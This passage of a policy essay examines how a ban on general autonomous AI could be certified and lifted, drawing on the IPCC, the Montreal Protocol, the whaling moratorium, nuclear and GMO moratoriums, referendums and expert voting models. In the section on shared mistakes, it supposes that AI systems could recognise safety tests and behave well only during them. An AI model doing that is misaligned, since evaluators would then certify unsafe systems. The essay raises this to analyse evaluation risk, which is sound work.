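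The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* series, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, according to the report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

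The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the UN panel. Governments, companies and campaigners meet for up to two days a year to hear the panel's report, and the two co-chairs write a summary. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The summary's four areas of emerging agreement, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cover AI's promise for development, unequal access to the technology, human rights and the need for cooperation, but not limits on what AI systems can do.

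| Body | Output | Can it recommend policy? | Can it certify that a ban may end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Annual report and briefs | No, its reports must be non-prescriptive | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Report on the evidence | It makes no specific recommendations | No |
| Global Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | Governments may agree on shared priorities, which bind nobody | No |

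The UN panel has told member states that it is ready to take on new tasks, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review that starts in 2027. The Assembly could then ask the panel directly whether a set of exit criteria has been met. But Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, so a treaty would still have to give the answer legal force. The panel's leaders might also refuse to answer. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations with the first report because they thought this would politicise the panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

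### How forty experts agree

The UN panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect every member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report does not explain how the panel settles disagreements or how much agreement counts as a consensus. They also think the report smooths over disputes that the panel's mandate requires it to document. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to publish rules for handling disagreements.

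A vague standard does limited harm in a survey of the evidence, because readers can examine the evidence themselves, but it would do much more harm when a panel certifies that the ban may end. On a panel of 40, "broad consensus" could mean 39 members or 27, and whether the ban ends might depend on which number is meant.

Other procedures are more explicit about disagreement. Under the Safety Report's rules, as summarised in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the writers should work towards consensus, and the report may note dissenting views. Before the UN settled its panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve each report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if necessary, and that dissent be recorded. This would have prevented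 a few dissenters from blocking a finding while still showing readers how many disagreed.

Choosing the experts for a certifying panel is harder than counting their votes. The UN panel includes people who study languages, children's rights, health and ethics, because its reports cover all of these. Only some members could judge whether a method for controlling a very capable AI system works, and the rest would have to defer to them. A certifying panel could be limited to specialists in AI control, but governments would then argue over who counts as a specialist. A panel drawn mostly from safety researchers might well reach a different conclusion from one drawn mostly from engineers who build the systems.

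Agreement between panels can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The Safety Report lists at least four members of the UN panel, including Bengio, among its contributors. If both bodies announced that the exit criteria had been met, their opinions would not be fully independent.

### The IPCC: approval line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects from the nominees. The authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and must agree on each line by consensus. The authors attend and can object to wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report without debating each line.

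The IPCC judges how probable a finding is, rather than polling scientists to measure consensus. It uses fixed terms, in which "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. In 2001 the panel considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. An AI treaty could use the same method and require, for example, virtual certainty that the danger has gone. That would avoid an argument over whether consensus means agreement among 80 or 90 percent of researchers.

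The governments' power to edit has affected the summary's content. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, delegates cut most of the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained publicly that they had removed nearly three quarters of the text. The chapter remained, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

If governments had to approve a report on an AI ban line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, every delegation would concentrate on the sentence stating that the criteria for ending the ban have been met. One government could block that sentence, and the likely compromise would be a vaguer one that both sides could quote. The procedure would therefore make it less likely that the ban is lifted too early, but more likely that it is kept longer than needed. Even an approved sentence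 would not change any state's obligations, just as IPCC summaries don't, because states negotiate their climate commitments separately.

One important advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss the science later. The UN's AI panel has given up this advantage in exchange for independence. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so a government that dislikes them can point out that it never agreed to them.

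### The Montreal Protocol: votes that bind the losers

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, connects expert advice to binding rules. The states in the protocol can change its limits through what the text calls an adjustment:

1. At least every four years, panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
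2. A state proposes a new limit, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the states meet.
3. The states try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the proposal needs two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. Six months after the official notice, the new limit binds every state in the protocol, including any that voted against it.

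The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. The states have always adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote presumably discouraged holding out.

An adjustment can change the limit on a chemical that the protocol already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues' draft makes a similar distinction between technical changes and amendments.

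The Montreal Protocol's expert panels report on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes for the chemicals that deplete it, and governments decide what to do. The experts do not have to announce a consensus that the ozone layer is safe. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who know whether a substitute works. In the protocol's early years, commercial interests increasingly aligned with the science because manufacturers found substitutes faster than they had expected. The protocol is therefore a poor test of what happens when a scientific finding conflicts with the political majority's position.

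Exemptions have tested the relationship between experts and states more severely. States may ask to keep using a banned chemical where no feasible alternative exists, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers. Experts review the requests and the states decide. In 2003 the states could not agree on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that American farmers in particular wanted to keep, and had to call an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. The dispute was partly about cost, since an alternative can work well and still be too expensive for a strawberry grower. Experts can estimate the cost, but whether a farmer should bear it is a political question.

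Adjustments have nearly always made rules stricter, whereas an AI certifier would be asked to loosen them. A state that is outvoted on a stricter limit must still obey it, and the rest of the world is safer as a result. If a state is outvoted on lifting an AI ban, it can keep its own ban but loses the treaty's protection.

### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling is a closer precedent, because the members of the International Whaling Commission promised to review it on scientific advice. The commission was created by the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which fifteen governments signed in 1946 to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. Each member has one vote, and changing a catch limit requires three quarters of the votes cast for or against. The convention requires such changes to "be based on scientific findings". A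 member that objects in time is not bound by the change, an option the Montreal Protocol does not give to outvoted members.

Any state may join the International Whaling Commission, whether or not it hunts whales. For its first decades the commission served the whaling industry, and it often set catch limits too high to keep the largest species from collapsing. Membership more than doubled between the early 1970s and 1982, and most of the new members did no commercial whaling.

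In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. This was 78 percent of the votes cast for or against, and the proposal would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. The commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban on all stocks. The new rule committed the commission to keep the ban under review, complete a comprehensive assessment by 1990, and "consider modification" of the zero limits. It did not specify what result would require a change, and the limits had no expiry date.

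The 1982 vote also reversed the effect of the three-quarters rule. Just over a quarter of the voters could now stop the ban from being lifted, whereas previously that share could stop one from being adopted.

### A catch procedure that nobody used

The Scientific Committee had assessed some of the main stocks by 1990. Five teams also designed competing procedures for setting catch limits more safely. Testing these on real whales would have meant resuming the hunt, so the committee tested them on whale populations simulated over a hundred years. In some simulations the surveys overestimated the number of whales, and in others whalers had under-reported past catches or the environment had deteriorated. In 1991 the committee chose the procedure that became the core of the Revised Management Procedure.

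The procedure requires only the catch history and regular estimates of whale numbers. It sets the catch limit at zero for a stock below 54 percent of its original size and raises it as the stock grows above that level. Poor data lead to a lower limit, and without new surveys the limit eventually falls to zero.

The committee had therefore certified something that the ban prevented it from trying, and an AI certifier would have to do the same. Simulation was persuasive for whales because biologists know the main factors that determine population size (births, deaths and catches) and could deliberately simulate problems with each. AI researchers could simulate some failures in the same way, but they do not have a comparably complete list of what could go wrong.

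At the commission's 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure, but the commission did not adopt it. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that he could no longer justify speaking for a committee whose work the commission treated with such disregard. A year later the commission accepted the procedure in principle but declined to use it until the members agreed on a wider scheme of inspection and observation.

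They had good reason to want inspectors, because Russian scientists had recently revealed that Soviet fleets had killed about 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere while reporting fewer than 3,000. A sound catch limit does not protect whales if captains ignore it, and the first condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly depends on developers' conduct.

Britain, Australia and New Zealand opposed commercial whaling altogether, so no inspection scheme would have persuaded them to allow it. Negotiations over the inspection scheme stalled in 2006. That year the commission declared, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because changing the catch limits still required a three-quarters majority.

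### Japan's departure

Several countries found ways around the whaling ban. Norway objected in 1982 and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s, after the United States threatened its fishing rights, but continued to catch whales under a clause that lets each government issue permits for research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. If an AI ban had a research exception, somebody other than the state running a project would need to approve that project.

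In September 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and made future decisions easier to pass. The International Whaling Commission rejected it by 41 votes to 27. The 27 votes were 40 percent of those cast for or against, and changing the catch limits required 75 percent. Japan announced its departure that December and left on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. It said it would calculate its catch limits with the method that the commission had asked its scientists to develop, so the method came into use outside the commission.

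The whaling countries think the ban was kept needlessly, and they have a strong argument. The Scientific Committee included scientists from both whaling and anti-whaling countries, so its unanimous recommendation was about as clear a scientific consensus as an international body is likely to produce. The recommendation did not end the ban, because the rule committed governments only to "consider" a change. The committee had also found only that catch limits could protect the stocks if whalers obeyed them, while many governments wanted to know whether whalers would obey them, or whether anyone should kill whales at all.

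The drafters of an AI ban could avoid part of this trouble by stating what a positive finding would trigger and by including inspection and any ethical conditions in the exit criteria from the start. A completely automatic trigger would be dangerous, though. If the whale procedure had been wrong, surveys would probably have shown the stocks declining in time to stop the hunting, but a mistaken finding about general autonomous AI might leave no such opportunity. Governments should therefore be able to refuse to lift the ban even when the scientists agree that the criteria are met, but they should have to give their reasons, so that others can tell whether they doubt the finding or have changed the test.

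### A universal body or a small council

The main argument for a universal body is that lifting a ban would affect every country. If the United States and China lifted it by themselves, as they could under Scher and colleagues' draft, more than 190 other countries would bear the risk without a vote. States that had no part in the decision would also have less reason to enforce whatever rules replaced the ban, and developers could move to those states. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the UN a political legitimacy that other forums lack but also makes agreement harder.

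The first Global Dialogue supports that warning. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that statements from the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments gave top priority to help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups gave it to safety. Governments with these priorities might vote to end a ban in return for cheap access to the technology. In the whaling commission, critics similarly accused Japan of trading aid for votes, which Japan denied.

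A small council could act faster and would include the governments best able to enforce its decisions. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Most of the places where anyone could break a ban on a large scale are therefore in these two countries, and a ban that either government ignored would be much less effective, however many other countries voted for it. But these two governments have the most to gain from ending the ban, and each might agree to end it mainly because it suspected the other of cheating.

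Neither arrangement is close to existing. The American delegate told the General Assembly that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, according to the Inquirer. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs must try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Such understandings would fall far short of an agreement to impose or end a ban.

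The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes a more modest step, a framework agreement with annexes that governments would negotiate separately. They would also share a system for evaluating the most advanced models. The agreement would not ban anything, but it could give a later treaty a tested way of gathering evidence.

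A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's could be a compromise between the two designs. Lifting the ban could require the consent of the leading AI states and of a majority of the other countries. The other countries could then stop the United States and China from lifting it too early, but could not outvote these two governments, whose cooperation the ban depends on. But more governments could block the end of the ban, so there would be a greater risk of keeping it after it was no longer needed. If a leading AI state lost such a vote and withdrew, as Japan did, the treaty would no longer cover a large share of the world's computing power.

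## Legislatures, referendums and public consent

Even if an international body voted to lift a ban on general autonomous AI, most of its members would also have to change their own laws, which is normally a job for elected legislators. A legislature could end a purely national ban at any time, whatever the ban's exit criteria, because it can repeal any ordinary law.

### Lawmakers or an agency

The main argument for leaving the decision to legislators is that how much risk to accept is a value judgement, on which experts have no special authority. Legislators routinely make such choices, and voters can remove them for choosing badly. Legislators can also consider matters that the exit criteria omit, such as unemployment. The threat of removal is a weaker safeguard here than usual, though, since voters can only remove legislators after the mistake.

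An expert agency knows more about the technology than a legislature does, and its staff can follow one question for decades while legislators come and go. The agency normally has to publish its reasons, so outsiders can check them and courts can review them. A legislature needs only a majority to act, and its members may vote the same way for unrelated reasons.

### Combining the two

Many laws give both a role. *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell 2006), written for the Wisconsin legislature, compares the rules of 20 American states. Most of the rules apply to one plant at a time, but rules designed the same way would also work for lifting a general ban.

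| Design | Example in 2006 | If the legislature or voters do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's finding is enough | Wisconsin | The finding takes effect |
| The finding takes effect unless the legislature objects | California | The finding takes effect |
| The agency's decision needs the legislature's approval | Vermont | The restriction stays |
| The agency's decision needs the voters' approval | Oregon | The restriction stays |
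| The legislature makes the findings itself, and voters must also approve | Massachusetts | The restriction stays |

California's version, which Lovell calls "passive review", is the most elaborate. According to the text in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), it works as follows:

1. The state's energy commission finds that the exit criterion is met and reports its reasons to the legislature.
2. Either house can reject the finding within 100 legislative days, by a majority of its members. It must give reasons and, if possible, tell the commission what would satisfy the criterion.
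3. The commission then reconsiders and may make the same finding again.
4. The second finding takes effect after another 100 legislative days unless both houses pass a law to annul it.

One house can therefore make the experts answer its objections, but it cannot overrule them by itself if they stand by their finding.

Congress could not copy the second step. A federal law once let either house of Congress cancel the government's decision not to deport someone, and the House of Representatives used it against Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The ruling does not cover state legislatures, which are governed by their own constitutions.

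The ruling makes the choice between the two mixed designs more important at the federal level. Suppose an agency found that an AI ban could end and the president agreed. If the finding took effect unless Congress objected, opponents would have to pass a law and then override the president's veto with two thirds of each house, so 34 senators could protect the finding. If the finding took effect only after Congress passed a law, a majority in either house could keep the ban. The second design protects better against lifting the ban too early, but makes it easier to keep the ban for too long.

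A repeal that ignores the exit criteria would need the same approval as the ban itself. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but to enact a ban like Sanders and Casar's they would need President Trump's signature or two thirds of each house. Once a ban was law, either house could block its repeal, and so could a president whose veto Congress failed to override. But a single election could give opponents of the ban the presidency and both houses, which would allow them to repeal it.

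### California's waste criterion

California's ban on new nuclear plants has had a written exit criterion since 1976. The energy commission may not approve a plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and has federal approval. The law exempted reactors at two named sites.

The California Energy Commission first considered the question in January 1978 and found that the criterion was not met. Three utilities asked it to reconsider. Ryan (1978), in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, told federal regulators that the commission had refused but had called its finding merely advisory. The commission expected significant developments soon, promised to keep the question under review, and listed several federal projects due by the early 1980s that might change its answer.

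It has never changed its answer, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). Federal law required the government to start collecting spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but the project ran into technical, legal and managerial problems and lost its funding in 2011.

California's criterion is lenient in that it requires an approved disposal method, not a working site. But only the federal government can approve a method, so California can do nothing to meet the criterion. A national AI ban that could not end until an international panel reached a finding would have the same weakness. The panel might never reach one, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the ban.

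California's ban has lasted both because the criterion remains unmet and because no majority of legislators has wanted to remove it, though they could have done so at any time. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), a Sierra Club article that supports the ban, reports half a dozen failed attempts to get around the criterion in 20 years. In April 2026 a committee of the state Assembly rejected an exemption for small reactors. The sponsor of a second bill, which would have exempted designs licensed since 2005, then replaced the exemption with a study. The Assembly passed the final version by 71 to 1, and the governor signed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). The energy commission must finish the study by January 2028 and recommend any changes to the ban.

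### Six repeals without a disposal site

Other states show how much the majority matters. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, lists six that have fully repealed their restrictions: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. In 2006 all six required some finding about waste disposal. Their legislatures changed the law even though the country still has no permanent disposal site and the NRC has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

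Governors and legislators who lifted nuclear moratoriums mostly pointed to the benefits of nuclear power. They cited the climate and the economy, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, was keeping a campaign promise to expand nuclear power, Kaufman reports in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*.

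New Jersey also replaced its disposal requirement, which the State of New Jersey's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Lifting 50 Year Nuclear Moratorium* (2026) calls "an outdated standard that cannot be met". A state official can now approve a plant if its waste *storage* is safe and complies with NRC rules. Kentucky had also changed its disposal requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

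There is a reasonable case for the new test. The governor's office says that the approved storage methods have a perfect safety record in the United States. If so, the drafters of the 1970s may have picked the wrong problem, and waiting for their standard to be met would have prolonged the ban needlessly. But a standard isn't outdated just because nobody can meet it, since an unsafe technology would also keep failing a sound test. If researchers still couldn't control general autonomous AI after 20 years, legislators could call the exit criteria outdated too.

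The repeals were also less risky than ending an AI ban would be, because a new reactor still needs a federal licence, whereas a country that repealed its only AI ban might have no second regulator. Opponents in California argue that the federal protection is getting weaker. Christie quotes Haakon Williams, who runs the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, as saying that it would be reckless to lift the state's ban while the federal government is loosening its safety rules.

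Montana's old nuclear law required a statewide vote as well as findings on safety and waste, but legislators were able to repeal it. Voters are sure of a say only if the constitution guarantees it. Hawaii put its restriction in the state constitution, which requires a two-thirds vote of both legislative houses for a new nuclear plant. An AI ban with this protection would be much harder to end, whether too early or after it had served its purpose.

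### Wisconsin's "prove it first" mining law

In April 1998 Wisconsin adopted an exit criterion based on examples. Mining sulfide ore can release acid and heavy metals. A company that wanted to mine it had to show that a similar mine in the United States or Canada had operated for ten years without polluting, and that such a mine had been closed for ten years without polluting. Regulators had to base their decision on groundwater or surface water measurements, according to Justia's *2017 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2017).

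The law passed by 29 votes to 3 in the Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly. The Sierra Club's *History and background* says the state's Department of Natural Resources then weakened the law by letting a company cite one mine as its example for operation and another for closure. The campaigners thought legislators had meant a single mine to pass both tests. An agency can therefore loosen a criterion through interpretation, without a vote. Even so, the department never determined that any company had met the standard, according to Infosuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*.

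Wisconsin legislators repealed the state's mining moratorium in 2017, by 19 votes to 14 in the Senate and 53 to 38 in the Assembly. Scott Walker, who had voted for the moratorium as a member of the Assembly, signed the repeal as governor. He said that technology had improved since 1998 and that the risk of pollution had fallen (WPR, *Gov. Walker signs bill lifting mining moratorium*). Companies now have to use technology that is "capable" of complying with the state's environmental laws.

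This ban ended because the legislative majority changed, and the new majority repealed the criterion instead of applying it. Walker may have been right about the technology. The old test was slow, because a better way of closing mines could not qualify until ten years after somebody had used it. But the test existed to check claims like his, and the legislature could accept his claim without any example, which an agency under the old law could not have done.

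An AI ban could use a criterion similar to Wisconsin's for sulfide mining, such as ten years of safe operation somewhere else. Its advantage is relying on experience instead of predictions. Wisconsin could wait for examples because other places allowed sulfide mining. But under a worldwide AI ban, nobody could lawfully produce the example, and under a national ban, it would have to come from a country that had already taken the risk, possibly exposing everyone else to it.

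### Switzerland's five extensions

The Swiss ban on growing genetically modified crops had an expiry date but no formal exit criterion. In November 2005, 55.6 percent of voters approved it for five years (Times Higher Education, 2005), with majorities in all 26 cantons (Swissinfo, *Swiss back GMO moratorium and labour law*). According to the Swiss Federal Council's report on a later extension, *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes*, supporters wanted to market Swiss farm produce as free of genetic modification, respect the public's dislike of genetically modified food, and allow time for research. Field trials stayed legal so that scientists could study the risks before the ban expired.

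Switzerland kept its ban on genetically engineered crops after a national research programme, which ran from 2007 to 2011, found no environmental risks specific to genetic engineering in farming. TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians* reports the programme's conclusion more broadly, as "no risk of any kind for health or the environment". Parliament had already extended the ban in 2010, and it did so again in 2013 and 2017, citing public opposition and the marketing of Swiss produce.

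Parliament also declined to prepare for the end of the ban. In 2017 it rejected the government's plan for special growing zones and rules to keep genetically modified and ordinary crops apart, and it cancelled the government's duty to write detailed rules while the ban lasted. When the government proposed the next extension, it cited the gaps in those rules as a problem. Opponents of lifting an AI ban could block preparations in the same way by refusing to fund the regulator that would have to take over.

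By then the technology had changed too. Gene editing can alter a plant without adding foreign genes, and the government said it lacked the data to judge the effects, so the 2012 findings no longer covered the whole question. AI changes much faster than crop technology, so a finding that took five years to produce could be out of date when it was published.

The Swiss parliament extended the country's genetic engineering moratorium in 2021 and again in 2025, this time until the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* by the SECB, the government's biosafety committee. The lower house had voted for the latest extension by 153 to 42, Bluewin reports in *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. A separate law on gene-edited plants, now in preparation, would require an environmental risk assessment for each plant, according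 to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*.

A lasting majority kept this ban, although researchers had largely answered the original safety question. If the ban's purpose was safety, critics can fairly say it was kept needlessly. But many Swiss voters did not want the crops, and no scientific finding obliges them to change their minds. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow the same outcome, because it requires "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus.

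### Polls

The Future of Life Institute published a national US poll with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should build superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Thezvi treats this as 64 percent agreement with the Statement, but the view Hardin describes covers only the Statement's first condition, scientific agreement. Once scientists agreed, some of these respondents might accept superintelligence and others might still refuse, so the poll doesn't show what would count as the public's own consent.

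The institute's president, Max Tegmark, drew a stronger conclusion from another result, saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. His 95 percent includes people who were undecided or wanted only light regulation. A company could bias a poll in the other direction by asking whether people want AI that cures cancer.

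A Swiss poll shows that support for a ban also differs from dislike of the technology. *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* reports that 73 percent rejected genetically modified crops, while 79 percent supported extending the ban. At least 6 percent therefore wanted the ban without rejecting the crops, perhaps because they wanted more research. The agrochemical companies Syngenta and Bayer finance the platform that ran the survey, but they are unlikely to have slanted a result that went against their interests.

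Drafters who wanted to use polls could reduce these problems by fixing the question in the law that creates the ban, naming an independent pollster, and requiring the same result in several polls over a period of, say, two years. Sampling error would be a minor issue, since a random sample of 1,000 people is usually accurate to within about three percentage points. Persuasion would be a bigger issue, because developers would have good reason to spend heavily on changing the result of a poll that could end the ban. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers colleagues at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks), according to thezvi.

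One reader of thezvi's post objected that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, has ever had strong public buy-in, so requiring it would keep the ban in place more or less forever. This overstates the history, but the objection is partly right, because people often come to accept a technology by using it, and a ban prevents that.

### Referendums and citizens' assemblies

A referendum has clearer rules than a poll. Every eligible voter can take part, both sides can campaign, and the result can bind the government. Swiss constitutional changes require a majority of cantons as well as of voters, so a few large cities cannot decide alone. It is less clear how large a majority would count as "strong", and the 55.6 percent that began the Swiss ban might not be enough.

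Campaign money can affect the outcome of a referendum. In June 1976, California's voters rejected a ballot proposal for tougher limits on nuclear power after the industry had spent millions of dollars on the campaign. The legislature passed its own restrictions the same year, so elected representatives were more cautious than the voters.

Counting signatures can also cause disputes. In February 2026, Swiss campaigners submitted a proposal for another vote that would cover genetic engineering in farming, but it appeared to have too few valid signatures. Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026) reports that they planned a criminal complaint, claiming that at least 5,000 signatures had disappeared during an official recount. The United States would have a more basic problem, because its constitution makes no provision for a national referendum.

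A citizens' assembly brings together a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random, to hear evidence and make recommendations. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar for recombinant DNA, and its members learned much more about the subject than a voter or poll respondent normally would. But people who have spent weeks on a subject may no longer think like the public they represent, and whoever chooses the witnesses can influence them.

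Ireland used a citizens' assembly and a referendum to end its constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017 the assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge, recommended changing the ban. Parliament then put the question to voters, and about 66 percent approved the repeal in May 2018. The assembly's members had time to study the question, and the referendum let all voters decide it. The abortion dispute was mainly about values, but an assembly on ending an AI ban would also depend on experts to estimate the danger.

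A government should ask for the public's consent after the certifier has published its finding, because people who agreed earlier would be agreeing to a risk that nobody had yet estimated. The question should also name the systems that the government wants to allow, since people who consent to one generation of AI may not consent to the next.

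## Voting rules and what happens if no one decides

Any law that lets legislators, referendum voters or an expert panel end a ban needs a rule for counting their votes. It must also specify what happens if the vote is inconclusive or never takes place. The right rule depends partly on how confident the certifier should be before the ban ends.

### How sure the certifier must be

The earlier comparison of expected losses set a limit on the probability of danger. The same comparison gives a minimum for *s*, the probability that the systems are safe enough to allow. If *C* is the cost of premature lifting and *D* the cost of needless retention, lifting is the better choice when

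*s* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If *C* is again 99 times *D*, the threshold is 99 percent, so safety must be more than 99 times as likely as danger.

Suppose that 15 independent experts vote on whether the systems are safe, that each is right 80 percent of the time, and that safety and danger seemed equally likely beforehand. An expert is four times as likely to vote yes if the systems are safe (80 percent) as if they are not (20 percent), so each yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by four and each no vote divides them by four. A 10–5 vote has a margin of five, which gives odds of 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, and easily meets the 99 percent standard. A 9–6 vote gives odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 percent, and narrowly misses it. For this panel, the standard therefore amounts to a two-thirds majority.

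A more sceptical starting point requires more yes votes. If the odds of safety were 1 to 99 before the vote, ten yes votes would bring them to only about 10 to 1, and the panel would need an eleventh.

The calculation also counts only the margin, so a 53–48 vote on a panel of 101 would give the same 1,024 to 1 as a 10–5 vote on a panel of 15. Hardly anyone would end a ban on a vote as close as 53–48, and they would be right to hesitate, because the calculation treats 101 opinions as 101 separate pieces of evidence.

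### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the classic result about such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two assumptions: all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each expert is right 80 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 90 percent of the time, and in a group of 15, 99.6 percent.

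A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. Experts who have read the same misleading test report tend to make the same mistake even if they have never met. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem for voters who share influences. Larger groups still do better than small ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability that their evidence points the right way. If the evidence on AI safety were misleading in one case out of ten, even a thousand experts would be wrong about that often.

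Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, is also doubtful here. People who are usually right about AI may usually be wrong about a new kind of system, and nobody has a track record of certifying general autonomous AI. Adding members can make a panel worse if they know much less than the existing members. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it can support a vote on how likely a disaster is but gives much less guidance on how much risk people should accept.

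### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

A shared mistake can weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote. Suppose that in 5 percent of the cases where the systems are unsafe, a flaw in the evidence makes all 15 experts vote yes, perhaps because the systems recognised the safety tests and behaved well during them. Even if experts always approved safe systems, a unanimous yes vote would raise the odds of safety by at most a factor of 20 (1 divided by 0.05). The probability of safety would then be only about 95 percent, below the threshold.

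A unanimous vote is weak evidence of safety when each expert is right 80 percent of the time. Fifteen such experts would all approve a safe system only 3.5 percent of the time, because usually at least one would be mistaken. If a flaw leads all fifteen to approve an unsafe system 5 percent of the time, a 15–0 vote would lower the odds of safety from even to about 0.7 to 1.

A 10–5 vote would still pass, since five dissenters show that the flaw has not fooled everybody. A real flaw would probably be less complete. Suppose instead that it makes each expert 95 percent likely to vote yes, again in 5 percent of unsafe cases:

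| Vote | Odds of safety if the experts are independent | Odds of safety with the shared flaw | Above 99 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–6 | 64 to 1 | 67 to 1 | No |
| 10–5 | 1,024 to 1 | 833 to 1 | Yes |
| 12–3 | 262,144 to 1 | 163 to 1 | Yes |
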